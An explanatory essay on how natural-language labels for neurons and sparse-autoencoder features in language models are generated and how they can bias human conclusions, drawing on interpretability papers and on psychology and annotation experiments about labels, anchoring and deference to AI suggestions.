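# How natural-language feature labels shape and bias human conclusions in interpretability

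## How model features get their labels

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a neural network turns an input into an output. A large language model does this with billions of numbers, none of which comes with a name. Researchers therefore attach short descriptions in ordinary language, called labels, to the parts of a network they have studied. Examples are "deception" and "song titles". Other people then reason from these labels, and they can draw a wrong conclusion even when a label is accurate.

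### Neurons, features and circuits

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains many neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights learned in training, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. The output is the neuron's activation on that token. The neuron is active when its activation passes a threshold, which Feldhus and Kopf (2025) set at zero in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of labelling methods.

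Neurons are hard to label because many are polysemantic, meaning that each activates on several seemingly unrelated kinds of text. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept. If that is right, a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, such as a large increase in one neuron's activation together with a small decrease in another's.

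A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by the company Anthropic. Write the model's activations at one layer, on one token, as a list of numbers $\mathbf{x}$. The SAE approximates that list as

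$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, $F$ is the number of features in the dictionary, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction belonging to feature $i$, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is that feature's activation, which is never negative. Training lowers the sum of two costs. One is the squared distance between the approximation and the original. The other grows with the total activation of the features, and it pushes most of them to zero, so that a few features have to account for each token. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any given token. The approximation captured at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's activations, so some of what the model computes may lie outside the dictionary before anyone has labelled anything.

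Neither of those two loss terms measures meaning. For each feature, the SAE produces only a direction and an index number. The feature that Templeton and colleagues call "Golden Gate Bridge" has the identifier 34M/31164353 in their dictionary.

A circuit is a set of connected neurons or features that researchers say carries out one computation. One much-studied circuit, in the small version of OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, identifies the indirect object of a sentence. After "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", it makes the model more likely to predict "Mary". People labelled the parts of that circuit by hand, and in 2025 Feldhus and Kopf still listed labelling arbitrary circuits automatically as an open problem. Language models now write most of the labels for single neurons and features.

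### From activations to a phrase

Auto-interpretation means having a language model write the labels. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its version of the procedure with a real feature.

They first run the model under study on 10 million tokens of text, mostly from the web, in 256-token passages, and record where each feature is active. The example feature is active in passages that include "will return to about its", "will contractively return", "a return of responsibility", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat".

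Next they give a selection of these passages to a second language model, the explainer. In their main set-up, this is Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 70B, which receives 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each. Markers surround the tokens on which the feature is active, and the strength of each activation is listed after the excerpt. They prompt the explainer for a concise description of what the excerpts have in common. According to its description, the example feature is active on prepositions and verbs for "directional movement or change, often indicating a return, reversal, or shift in position". This is already somewhat broader than the five excerpts above, which all concern going back, because it begins with movement and change in general.

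Under the prompt's instructions, the explainer need not mention uninformative examples and must not list alternative interpretations. This keeps the label tidy, but a later reader cannot tell whether it fitted all 40 excerpts or only 25, or whether another description would have fitted nearly as well.

A scorer model then uses the label to predict which of a set of new passages activate the feature, and the label's score is the share of correct predictions. Paulo and colleagues mostly use Llama 3.1 70B for this step too. Finally, the label goes into a database. Paulo and colleagues released their labels together with Neuronpedia, a public website where users can look up a feature by its number and see its label next to example texts and statistics. Most people who read a label there did not help choose the excerpts it was based on.

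The method for language models dates from May 2023, though computer vision researchers had described neurons in words before then. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. GPT-4 received each text as a list of tokens, one per line, with the neuron's activation beside each token. OpenAI's summary of the work, under the same title, reports that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. Just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8 out of 1, and most of those belonged to neurons that the team did not find very interesting. Leo Gao, a member of the team, noticed early on that the labels tended to be too broad.

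Later pipelines kept the basic idea but mostly label SAE features, which got clearly better scores than neurons in tests by Paulo and colleagues. They show the explainer continuous text with the active tokens highlighted, and they cost far less to run. EleutherAI, the open-source research group behind the Paulo paper, estimated in July 2024 that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 with earlier methods.

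Changing which excerpts the explainer receives has the largest effect on what a label means. Paulo and colleagues found that the obvious choice, the top-activating examples (the passages on which the feature is most active), produces crisp labels that describe the strongest cases well and the weaker ones badly. Drawing excerpts from the whole range of activation produces labels that are more accurate on average, but some are too general to describe anything specific. A feature's label therefore depends partly on how the excerpts were sampled, which readers can't tell from the label itself.

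### Where a reader can go wrong

The most obvious problem is that a label can be false. One feature in the appendix to the Paulo paper activates on passages about food, often leftovers. When the explainer was given excerpts from the feature's whole activation range, it wrote a label about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. A model using that label to sort active from inactive passages was right 54 percent of the time, when guessing would have given about 50. With a label written from the top-activating examples, which did mention food, it was right 89 percent of the time. A researcher who had only the first label would wrongly conclude that the feature responds to grammar.

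A label can also be true of the examples behind it but not of the feature as a whole. In the same appendix, top-activating examples led the explainer to describe a feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. Excerpts from the whole activation range added "buff", "buffs" and Buffy, the heroine of a television series. The narrower label accurately summarized the excerpts the explainer had received, but anyone who took "buffer" as a description of the whole feature would be wrong.

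Recall and precision measure this kind of gap. A label's recall is the share of the feature's activating inputs that the label fits. Its precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the feature. EleutherAI give the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" has perfect recall but poor precision, because it also fits "stop" in "bus stop" and "full stop". The label "*stop* after *don't*" has perfect precision but lower recall, because it misses "stop" after "won't".

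It is debatable how much it matters when a label doesn't fit some of a feature's activations. Templeton and colleagues report that a feature they label "transit infrastructure" is strongly active on trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges, and weakly active on, among other things, mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use. They are not very concerned about very weak activations, because the strongest ones affect the model's behaviour most. That seems reasonable for people who work only with strong activations. But someone who sees the feature in a list of those active in a passage, without their strengths, could wrongly conclude that the passage is about transport.

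Readers can also overextend a label by applying it to kinds of text that nobody tested, or by assuming that it describes what a neuron causes as well as when it is active. OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring label might fail badly on untested kinds of text, since it only describes a correlation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) treats when a neuron is active and what it causes as separate claims that need separate tests. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might prepare the model to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. The label "full stops" would be accurate in both cases, so it would not show which of these the neuron does.

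Even an accurate label that hasn't been extended to new inputs can mislead readers through its everyday associations. Templeton and colleagues connected some features in Claude 3 Sonnet with lying, deception and power-seeking. They cautioned against reading much into the mere existence of these features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. The word "lying" fits all three, but in ordinary speech it also implies a speaker who knows the truth and means to hide it. Suppose such a feature is active while a model summarises a detective novel in which the butler lies. The label is correct, since the text is about a lie. But a reader who infers that the model is deceiving its user has taken the intention from the ordinary meaning of the word rather than from the activations.

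All of these mistakes lead to one or both of two errors. *Seeing absent structure* means concluding that a network contains a concept or computation that it does not. *Missing present structure* means overlooking one that it does contain. A single label can lead to both. Readers who see the label "the concept of a buffer" overlook the feature's response to "Buffy". They may also conclude that the network has a purely abstract idea of separation, when the feature may depend partly on the spelling that "buffer" and "Buffy" share.

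The two errors call for opposite checks. To avoid seeing structure that isn't there, a researcher can collect inputs that fit the label and check whether the feature is active on them. To find structure the label misses, the researcher can start from inputs that activate the feature and look for ones the label doesn't fit. The second check will still miss some structure, because a neuron may represent something people have no word for, a possibility OpenAI raised about its own method. Neither check catches an imported association, so the detective-novel label would pass both.

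### McDermott's renaming test

The worry about names is much older than sparse autoencoders. In 1976, the AI researcher Drew McDermott published *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, a funny attack on the field's habits. One of its targets was "wishful mnemonics". In a blog post, Paine (2009) explains that these are names for pieces of code that describe what the programmer would like the code to do instead of what it does, and adds that McDermott admitted to using them too.

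McDermott gave the example of a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. He writes, in a passage quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), that such a researcher "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself." His remedy was to rename the loop G0034 and then try to convince somebody that G0034 implements some part of understanding, which would show whether the case had depended on the name.

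Mitchell argues that the habit has survived and spread to the names of tests. Machines beat the human score on benchmarks with "reading comprehension" or "language understanding" in their titles, and news outlets reported that computers were getting better than people at reading, though the benchmarks measured only narrow versions of those skills. She considers the objection that such words are shorthand and experts know it, and replies that shorthand misleads the public and can unconsciously shape how experts themselves think. The claim about experts is more interesting but harder to establish. Mitchell supports it with quotations from company leaders and researchers, which show how people talk, but only an experiment on readers could show whether the words changed anyone's judgment.

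Feature labels have one advantage over UNDERSTAND, which is that an explainer model writes them after receiving data, whereas McDermott's programmer picked the name first and hoped that the program would live up to it. The test still applies, and it is easy to run because every SAE feature already has an uninformative identifier like G0034. An argument about the Golden Gate Bridge feature should still hold when the name is replaced with 34M/31164353, the passages on which the feature is active, and the results of any experiments on it. Such an argument mostly does hold, since Templeton and colleagues report that nearly all of the feature's strongest activations are references to the bridge. The inference from an active "lying" feature to a lying model does not hold, at least on the evidence of the detective novel.

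Renaming is harder for model features than it was for McDermott's programmer, who had only one loop to rename. Nobody can search or remember 34 million index numbers, so a catalogue of features without words would be close to useless. The test is practical for the handful of features on which a particular conclusion rests, and it works only if the researcher goes back to the passages themselves. Replacing a label with a number doesn't help if the researcher then consults the label to recall what the number stands for.

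## Experiments that give people labels as cues

McDermott's renaming test removes a name to find out whether an argument still holds without it. Since the 1930s, psychologists have run similar experiments in which they show everyone the same material, vary the word that goes with it, and compare what people remember or decide. More recent experiments do this with labels suggested by a language model. All of these experiments use pictures, interviews, reports or summaries rather than neurons or SAE features, so they apply to feature labels only by analogy.

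### Names and memory for pictures

In 1932, Carmichael, Hogan and Walter showed people ambiguous figures, gave each figure a name, and later asked them to redraw the figures. One figure looked roughly like an X. People drew it more like a table or more like an hourglass, depending on which name they had heard.

Later work suggests that the word affected how people drew the figure rather than how they saw it. Lupyan, in *From Chair to “Chair”* (2008), recounts that Hanawalt and Demarest argued in 1939 that the name had its effect at the moment of drawing. People were drawing a table or an hourglass with the help of the word, instead of copying a distorted memory of the X. When Prentice replaced the drawing task with a recognition task in 1954, the names no longer affected performance. The original figure may therefore still have been in memory, even for people whose drawings looked little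 like it.

Lupyan's own experiments used household objects. In the first, 18 people looked at 40 pictures of chairs and lamps from the IKEA catalogue, each for 0.3 seconds at a time. For half the pictures, they pressed a button to classify the object as a chair or a lamp, and for the other half, to say whether they liked it. They then saw the 40 pictures again, mixed with 40 similar ones that differed in colour, shape or a detail such as armrests, and said which they had seen before.

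Participants recognised 83 percent of the pictures they had judged for liking but only 62 percent of those they had classified. This is a very large effect (a standardised difference of 2.04, where 0.8 usually counts as large). They mistook new pictures for old ones about equally often in both cases. A second experiment with 18 other people, using chairs and tables, gave almost the same rates, 82 and 63 percent.

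Lupyan suggests this happens because the category name activates what a person knows about chairs in general, which then blends into the memory of the particular chair. People might remember a chair without armrests as having them, so the real one looks unfamiliar. If so, naming should impair memory for typical chairs more than for odd or ambiguous ones, because typical chairs are most strongly associated with the word. The results matched this prediction.

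The comparison is imperfect because classifying a chair and deciding whether you like it are different tasks, and people may look harder when forming a preference. Lupyan ran further experiments to address this and concluded that differences in how people first took in the pictures could not explain the whole effect. The participants also supplied the names themselves, whereas someone browsing a feature database reads names they didn't supply.

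In the first experiment of *Does added semantic information alter how you draw ambiguous ‘Mooney’ images* (Megla, Atar and Bainbridge, 2026), 118 people drew Mooney images from memory without a label, then drew them again with the object's name in front of them. A Mooney image is a picture reduced to two tones, so the object in it is hard to make out until someone says what it is. CLIP, a neural network that matches pictures to text, identified the objects more easily in the second set of drawings. That set also contained significantly fewer edge pixels, a rough measure of visual detail, which suggests that people recorded less of the image itself when they had the label.

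Since everyone in that experiment drew the labelled version second, tiredness or fading memory could account for some of the lost detail. In a second experiment, 120 people drew while looking at the image. The drawings they made with labels again had less detail, though CLIP was no better at identifying the objects in them. Megla and colleagues reported this work in a conference abstract that gives the direction of the effects but not their size.

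Names sometimes have no effect. In *Limits of Verbal Labels in Cognition* (2025), Chung, Williams and colleagues showed 200 students sets of three hard-to-recognise silhouettes for one second. Half the students first read a prompt such as "remember these trees", and the others read "remember these shapes". A second after the set disappeared, they chose which of two silhouettes from the same category had been in it. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that category names would help, but the two groups scored almost the same (1.13 with names and 1.17 without, on a scale where 0 is guessing). They calculated that the data were about four times as likely if names had no effect as if they had one. Names also gave no benefit when another 200 students did the task with warped photographs.

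A name therefore doesn't automatically change what people remember. It seems to matter more when they have to reconstruct something from memory than when they can compare it with what they just saw, although Lupyan's recognition tests show that names can have an effect without reconstruction. By analogy, researchers who argue from a feature's label days after looking it up are at greater risk of being misled by it than those who still have the passages on the screen, because they may have forgotten the details that didn't fit the label.

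### Suggested labels for text

In the picture experiments, the experimenter or the participant supplied the word. Someone reading a feature label usually gets it from a language model and has to decide whether it fits some text. Several recent studies of annotation (attaching categories to documents) resemble that situation more closely.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 350 annotators produced about 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 quotations from group conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Five people read each quotation and chose any labels that applied from a list of 20, such as "Not wanting to get the virus" and "Mistrust or Skepticism".

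One set of annotators worked without help. Others saw labels that GPT-4 had proposed for the same quotation, shown either as a line of suggested tags, as the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, or as options already highlighted in the form. The annotators always made the final choice.

A majority of the five annotators chose 40 percent of GPT-4's labels when they worked without its suggestions, and between 81 and 87 percent when they saw them, depending on the form of the suggestions. All five agreed on 8 percent of the labels when they worked unaided and on 38 percent when the labels were already highlighted. Telling people that the labels came from AI did little to weaken the effect. Schroeder and colleagues found the same pattern, somewhat weaker, with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, the model that Paulo and colleagues mainly used to label features.

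GPT-4's suggestions didn't save time. Annotators spent about 54 seconds on each quotation without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although the assisted groups also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. The assisted groups reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, with small to medium effects, but they did neither significantly better nor significantly worse on check questions with fairly clear answers.

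GPT-4's tags could change what someone analysing the finished dataset concludes about the community. Unaided annotators found "Basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 quotations, making it the rarest of the personal motives for vaccination. When annotators saw the tags as text, they found it in 19 of the same quotations, which tied it for second most common.

Experts may be harder to sway than paid crowdworkers, but there is little evidence on this. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) studied only four specialists in international policy, who labelled interviews about AI policy in India. Each specialist labelled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's suggestions, choosing from 20 topics for each paragraph. Agreement with GPT-4, corrected for chance, averaged 43.9 percent without suggestions and 71.5 percent with them. Labelling speed rose from 96 to 225 words a minute,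 excluding one specialist who was interrupted.

Choi and colleagues report an extremely small p-value for the rise in agreement, but they calculated it by treating every paragraph as a separate data point. Paragraphs from the same person aren't independent, and the four experts differed a lot. One went from 29 to 84 percent agreement, while another went from 60 to 62, so the average is little help in predicting what a fifth expert would do.

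An earlier stage of the same study is more relevant to feature labels, because the specialists had to come up with the topics themselves. Two of them started from a list of 22 topics that GPT-4 had written, and two started from nothing. The pair with the list spent most of their effort merging and deleting its entries, and finished with 12 topics. The unaided pair finished with 27. When all four met to agree on a final list, they included five topics that were not on GPT-4's list. One was "Policing & Surveillance", which covered about 6 percent of the material and which the specialists defended strongly. With only two people in each group, the difference could be due to personality. If the list did cause it, then people who had a list to edit missed structure that was present in the material because they looked less for topics that weren't on the list.

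People can still be influenced by a suggested label after being warned that it might bias them. Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, had six analysts label improvement plans written by Missouri school principals. Each analyst labelled some plans alone, some with a language model's suggestions, and some with suggestions plus an instruction to treat them sceptically because they might bias the analysis. Agreement with the model was 54.6 percent when analysts worked alone, 73.4 percent with suggestions and 71.4 percent with suggestions and the warning, so the warning removed very little of the increase. The analysts worked fastest after the warning, but practice may explain this because they all went through the three set-ups in the same order, with the warning last.

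In the Missouri study, however, Akter and colleagues found no significant difference in how often analysts used each of the 13 topics when working alone and when working with suggestions. People can agree more with a model about which paragraphs belong to a topic without using the topic more often overall. But the estimates were imprecise. For "Academic Goals", which analysts working alone found in about 35 percent of the passages, the estimated change was a drop of 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 8. The true change could easily have been large enough to matter, so this is weak evidence that the suggestions were harmless.

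### When following a label is reasonable

The India and Missouri studies both describe their results as anchoring bias, the tendency to keep a judgement too close to the first value one encounters. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic 1974 demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed 25 percent, and those who saw 65 guessed 45 percent. The wheel appeared random, so its number gave no information about the answer and should not have affected the estimates.

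A suggestion from a capable language model is not like that wheel. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, objects that people who follow advice they have reason to trust are using information, even on the occasions when the advice turns out to be wrong. A little arithmetic shows how far this objection reaches. Suppose there are two possible answers, equally likely beforehand. A reader working alone is right with probability $a$, a label is right with probability $q$, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the probability that the label is right is

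$$\frac{q(1-a)}{q(1-a) + a(1-q)}.$$

If a question has two possible answers, the reader is right 60 percent of the time, the label is right 85 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, then the label is right in 79 percent of their disagreements. A reader who knows these figures and wants to be right should therefore always follow the label. This would raise agreement with the label from 57 to 100 percent and the reader's accuracy from 60 to 85 percent, without any bias.

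A rise in agreement alone can't show that people reasoned badly. This applies to the New York quotations, where several answers may be defensible and there is no agreed list of correct ones. GPT-4's suggestions might have taught newcomers how to use a complicated list of labels, or they might have pulled people towards a peculiar reading of it. Schroeder and colleagues found that agreement was higher between GPT-4 and Llama than between either model and the unaided annotators, which is consistent with both explanations. The two models may apply "Health Education & Support" more accurately than crowdworkers do, or they may both apply it to a different range of cases.

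Even when deferring to a label is sensible, readers who always do so will agree with it whether it is right or wrong, so their agreement is no longer evidence for the label. Schroeder and colleagues measured how much this matters by grading GPT-4 against the annotators' majority decisions. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the decisions of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

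This is probably a bigger problem for feature labels than bias is, because it can happen even when everyone is rational. If a researcher reads the label "buffer", skims the passages and decides the label seems right, that is weaker confirmation than it appears. If five colleagues do the same with the same label, their checks are not independent.

### Wrong labels and meaningless ones

To test whether people rely too much on labels, a researcher needs to know the right answers and include some wrong labels. Rastogi and colleagues did this in two 2022 experiments that Collins reviews. Online workers predicted whether students would pass a class while seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85 percent accurate and chose practice examples that matched that figure. In the first experiment's test, they reversed 8 of the 36 predictions, which lowered the AI's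 accuracy to 58 percent.

Rastogi and colleagues describe workers who followed the AI's bad predictions as showing anchoring bias. Collins replies that the researchers had given the workers two good reasons to trust the AI: a stated accuracy figure and practice that matched it. Collins seems right, because people who don't know that a label is wrong may be reasonable to follow it. Experiments with wrong labels can therefore measure the harm from relying on labels, but they don't show that relying on them was foolish.

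Even the harm from labels is hard to judge without a comparison group that sees none. In Rastogi's second experiment, which had such a group, workers without the AI were more accurate when it was wrong and less accurate when it was right. Overall, the groups did about equally well because this AI was roughly as good as a person. Looking only at the AI's mistakes would have made its advice seem harmful.

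Collins goes further and thinks people usually give good advice too little weight. One piece of evidence is Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 studies, in which people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. But we can't tell from the average whether people overruled good advice or followed bad advice on tasks they did better themselves.

Bias is easier to identify when people's reliance on a label changes with something irrelevant to whether the label is true, or doesn't change with something relevant. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested both on 2,784 people. Each participant looked at ten tables from company reports and read a statement of the company's greenhouse gas emissions, "according to the AI". The researchers had written these statements by hand and knew from earlier expert work which were correct.

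The first three statements were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how people treated the remaining seven. Someone who noticed three errors in a row ought to trust the fourth statement less, so the result could mean that people's trust was too rigid, or that they checked each statement afresh and didn't need to trust any of them.

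A second comparison is easier to interpret. Some participants had to type in the correct value when they rejected a statement, and others didn't. Those who had to type rejected fewer incorrect statements and fewer correct ones. The typing requirement gave them no information about a company's emissions, so this difference can't be a sensible response to evidence. However, the effect was small, and accuracy was similar in both groups (68 percent with the requirement and 66 percent without).

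The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82 percent of statements with a misspelt or invented number, and about 77 percent of those that gave a number from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent when the number was in the table but did not fit the definitions they had been told to apply. Participants who viewed AI favourably missed more errors than sceptics.

Much of the 31 percent may come from misunderstanding the rule rather than from blind trust in the AI. In another table, the statement was correct, but seeing why required knowing two ways to count emissions from electricity. Only 21 percent of participants accepted it. The rest had misunderstood the rule and were not deferring to the AI. Beck and colleagues had no group without suggestions, so they can't separate the effect of the task's difficulty from the effect of the label.

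A meaningless label is the cue most like the wheel of fortune, because it carries no information to defer to. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested such labels on language models, which now read and score feature labels as well as write them. Five small, openly available models picked the better summary in each of 1,000 pairs. In most of the tests, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people compared 100 sampled pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92.

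The team first showed the pairs without labels. They then labeled summary 1 as written by a language model and summary 2 as produced by an older method, swapped those labels, or replaced them with a meaningless badge. The table gives the number of pairs, out of 1,000, in which each model chose summary 1.

| Model acting as judge | No labels | Language model / older method | Labels swapped | Meaningless badge |
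|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Without labels, the models split roughly evenly, as they should. Any kind of label produced a strong preference. Swapping the labels didn't reverse the result, as it would have if the models had simply favoured whatever carried the name "language model". The presence of labels, whatever their content, seems to have pushed most of the models towards summary 1. This is hard to defend as deference, because the labels carried no consistent message.

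Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much stronger models available now. As a remedy, they had each model first write notes on both summaries, with quotations as evidence, and then score the summaries from the notes alone. With the first set of labels still visible, Gemma then called 925 of the 1,000 pairs ties, and the other four models each called at least 820. The warning in Missouri told people to be sceptical without changing how they worked, whereas this procedure has the models collect evidence before they reach a verdict. Someone interpreting a feature could similarly write a description from the passages before looking at the label.

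### From annotation to feature labels

The annotation studies probably understate the influence of feature labels in one respect, because their participants could always check a suggestion against the text. Someone who reads a list of the features active in a passage often sees only the labels, without examples, and can do little but accept or ignore them.

Errors in feature labels are also often hard to spot. If a feature responds to both "buffer" and "Buffy", the label "buffer" may fit its strongest examples but is too narrow for the rest. This kind of error is more like an entry in an emissions table that violates a definition than a mistyped number. Readers can't catch it by checking the examples that produced the label, because the label fits them.

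How much readers should defer to a label depends on how good it is, and quality varies widely. Most of the neuron labels in OpenAI's 2023 work scored poorly, while many SAE features have good labels. People who know only that an AI wrote a label can't tell whether it is a good one. Showing a score next to the label would help if the score measured what the reader wanted to know.

The annotation experiments provide the least evidence about the step that matters most in safety research, which is whether people who accept that a feature fits texts about lying go on to conclude that the model is lying. They tested only whether people accept that a label fits a piece of text. The nearest parallel is Lupyan's chair experiment, though misremembering a chair is very different from forming a mistaken theory of a neural network. On Lupyan's account, people remembered armrests that came from the category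 rather than from the chair they had seen.

Feature labels would suit such an experiment better than interviews about vaccination, because recorded activations supply the right answers. Researchers could show people the same passages with no label, with the feature's own label, or with a label borrowed from another feature, and ask them to predict which new passages activate the feature. The group without a label would show whether the labels help on balance, and the borrowed labels would show how much a bad label harms predictions. To separate bias from reasonable trust, the researchers would also truthfully tell some participants that 90 percent of the labels in their set were accurate, and others that only half of theirs were. If both groups relied on the labels equally, they would be anchoring.

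## How people judge explanations of a model

Many researchers have studied how people read explanations of a neural network. These studies are closer to the use of feature labels than studies of chairs or vaccination interviews are, because the participants are trying to work out what a model is doing. But most of the explanations are heatmaps, coloured words or word lists, without labels. When researchers do name parts of a model, they usually show everyone the same names, so we can't tell from the results what difference the names made.

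### Believing a plausible explanation

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 online workers each. In one task, an image classifier guessed the species of a bird in a photo. Participants saw an explanation of the guess, such as a heatmap marking the parts of the photo that influenced it most, and judged whether the guess was right. With GradCAM, a widely used heatmap method, participants believed 72 percent of the correct guesses and 67 percent of the wrong ones. With three other methods, they believed between 54 and 63 percent of the wrong guesses.

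Kim and colleagues attribute participants' tendency to accept the classifier's guesses to confirmation bias, but nobody in the study judged guesses without an explanation. The researchers hid the species names so that people couldn't use what they knew about birds and had only the explanation to judge. Participants may have accepted the guesses mainly because they expect such software to work. Still, the explanations did little to help people spot mistakes. Other participants saw GradCAM heatmaps for four possible species and had to pick the correct species. They succeeded 71 percent of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26 percent of the time when it was wrong, which is about as often as by guessing.

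Kim and colleagues varied one verbal label, but it named the object in the photo rather than a part of the model. They ran the four-way choice on photos of everyday objects, with and without the object's true name. On photos that the classifier got right, accuracy with GradCAM was 51 percent without the name and 49 percent with it. With BagNet, another heatmap method, accuracy was 38 percent without the name and 35 percent with it. Kim and colleagues suggest that the name may have drawn people towards heatmaps that neatly covered the named object. This would resemble the influence of a feature label, but each difference has a standard error of more than 5 percentage points, so chance could easily explain both.

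An experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) includes the comparison groups that the bird task lacks. People studied five images with a classifier's output for each, then predicted its output on seven new images. While studying, one group saw explanatory heatmaps and another saw none. A third saw maps that marked the eye-catching parts of each image and contained no information about the classifier. This group made worse predictions than the group with no maps. The maps had no verbal labels, but the result suggests that an irrelevant explanation can be worse than no explanation.

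Explanations can also correct a false expectation. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) had 123 people predict how a model would answer questions about short passages. They had trained one model to find the last word of the question in the passage and give that word as its answer. Asked when the Latin version of "Norman" was first recorded, this model should answer "recorded", where a person would say "9th century".

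Participants who saw no explanation predicted this model's answer 16 percent of the time and gave the true answer 48 percent of the time, even though they saw the model's answer after every question. Other participants saw the ten words that had most influenced the model, highlighted by one of two methods. With the better method, they predicted the model's answer 69 percent of the time and gave the true answer 6 percent of the time. Some of this improvement may come from copying, because the highlighted words could include the answer.

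González and colleagues found that the explanation method that worked better for a model that defied expectations worked worse for a model that usually answered correctly (79 percent against 84). People can predict a sensible model fairly well from their own idea of the right answer, so good predictions don't prove that they have understood the explanation. A test of feature labels that used only typical examples would have the same problem. The study used no verbal labels, but its approach of testing people where the model defies expectations would work for labels too.

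### Reading expectations into the evidence

People can misread even an explanation with an explicit message. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from reviews. A darker red meant that a word had mattered more to a model's verdict on whether the review was positive or negative. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7. Schuff and colleagues chose the colours at random, so a word's colour did not depend on its length or meaning.

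The ratings mostly followed the colours. But participants also gave higher ratings to longer words, up to about eight letters, and to words with a strongly positive or negative meaning. One person gave a full stop a 3 despite its red colour, because they didn't see why a full stop would matter. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people partly answered the easier question of which words they would have found important themselves.

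Word length affected ratings again in a German study and in a third study that used colours from a real explanation method, but emotional meaning affected them only in the first study. Showing importance as bars instead of colours removed the effect of word length. Better design can probably fix a problem caused by the size of a coloured box more easily than one caused by a reader's opinion about full stops. People in these studies rated words in the model's input, so none of the studies tested labels for parts of the model.

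The task is harder when people have to work out the meaning themselves. Topic models are a useful comparison. These statistical tools find groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents, and they produce lists without names, much as an SAE produces features with only index numbers. In *Objectifying the Subjective*, Hingmire, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 36 people to name five unnamed lists each and explain their choices. Each list contained 25 words, with the most probable first.

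The researchers conclude that people anchor on a few words that stand out, then adjust their interpretation to fit the rest. One participant said that the first two words of a list, "logical" and "entailment", had suggested the label, and that they might have chosen "NLI" (natural language inference, a language-processing task) if that had come first. Of two others who read a list containing "lock", "thread" and "transaction", one called it "Operating Systems", after a university course, and the other thought of databases. Some participants connected words about Russia and Ukraine with the current war, although they knew the list came from US Senate speeches of 2015 to 2017.

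This is weaker evidence of anchoring than an experiment would provide. Hingmire and colleagues didn't reorder the words to see whether the labels changed, and people don't always know why they chose a label. Also, only one researcher coded the 180 explanations. But the account is plausible, and it suggests that the order of a feature's examples could affect the label a person writes.

Hingmire and colleagues also discuss a case where people drew a historical conclusion from such labels. In 2008, researchers studying computational linguistics papers named one list of words "Classical MT" and another "Statistical MT" (MT stands for machine translation). From these labels, they claimed that the field had gone through a paradigm shift. The claim may well be true, but the first list begins with "japanese", "method", "case" and "sentence", and the researchers supplied the word "classical" themselves.

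People who describe SAE features from examples can also miss patterns. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers saw the words and passages on which each feature was active, then wrote their own descriptions without a suggested label. They often named a subject, such as "text about politics", and overlooked a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns. A label that mentioned plural nouns might have helped them, so an experiment on labels should look for benefits as well as harm.

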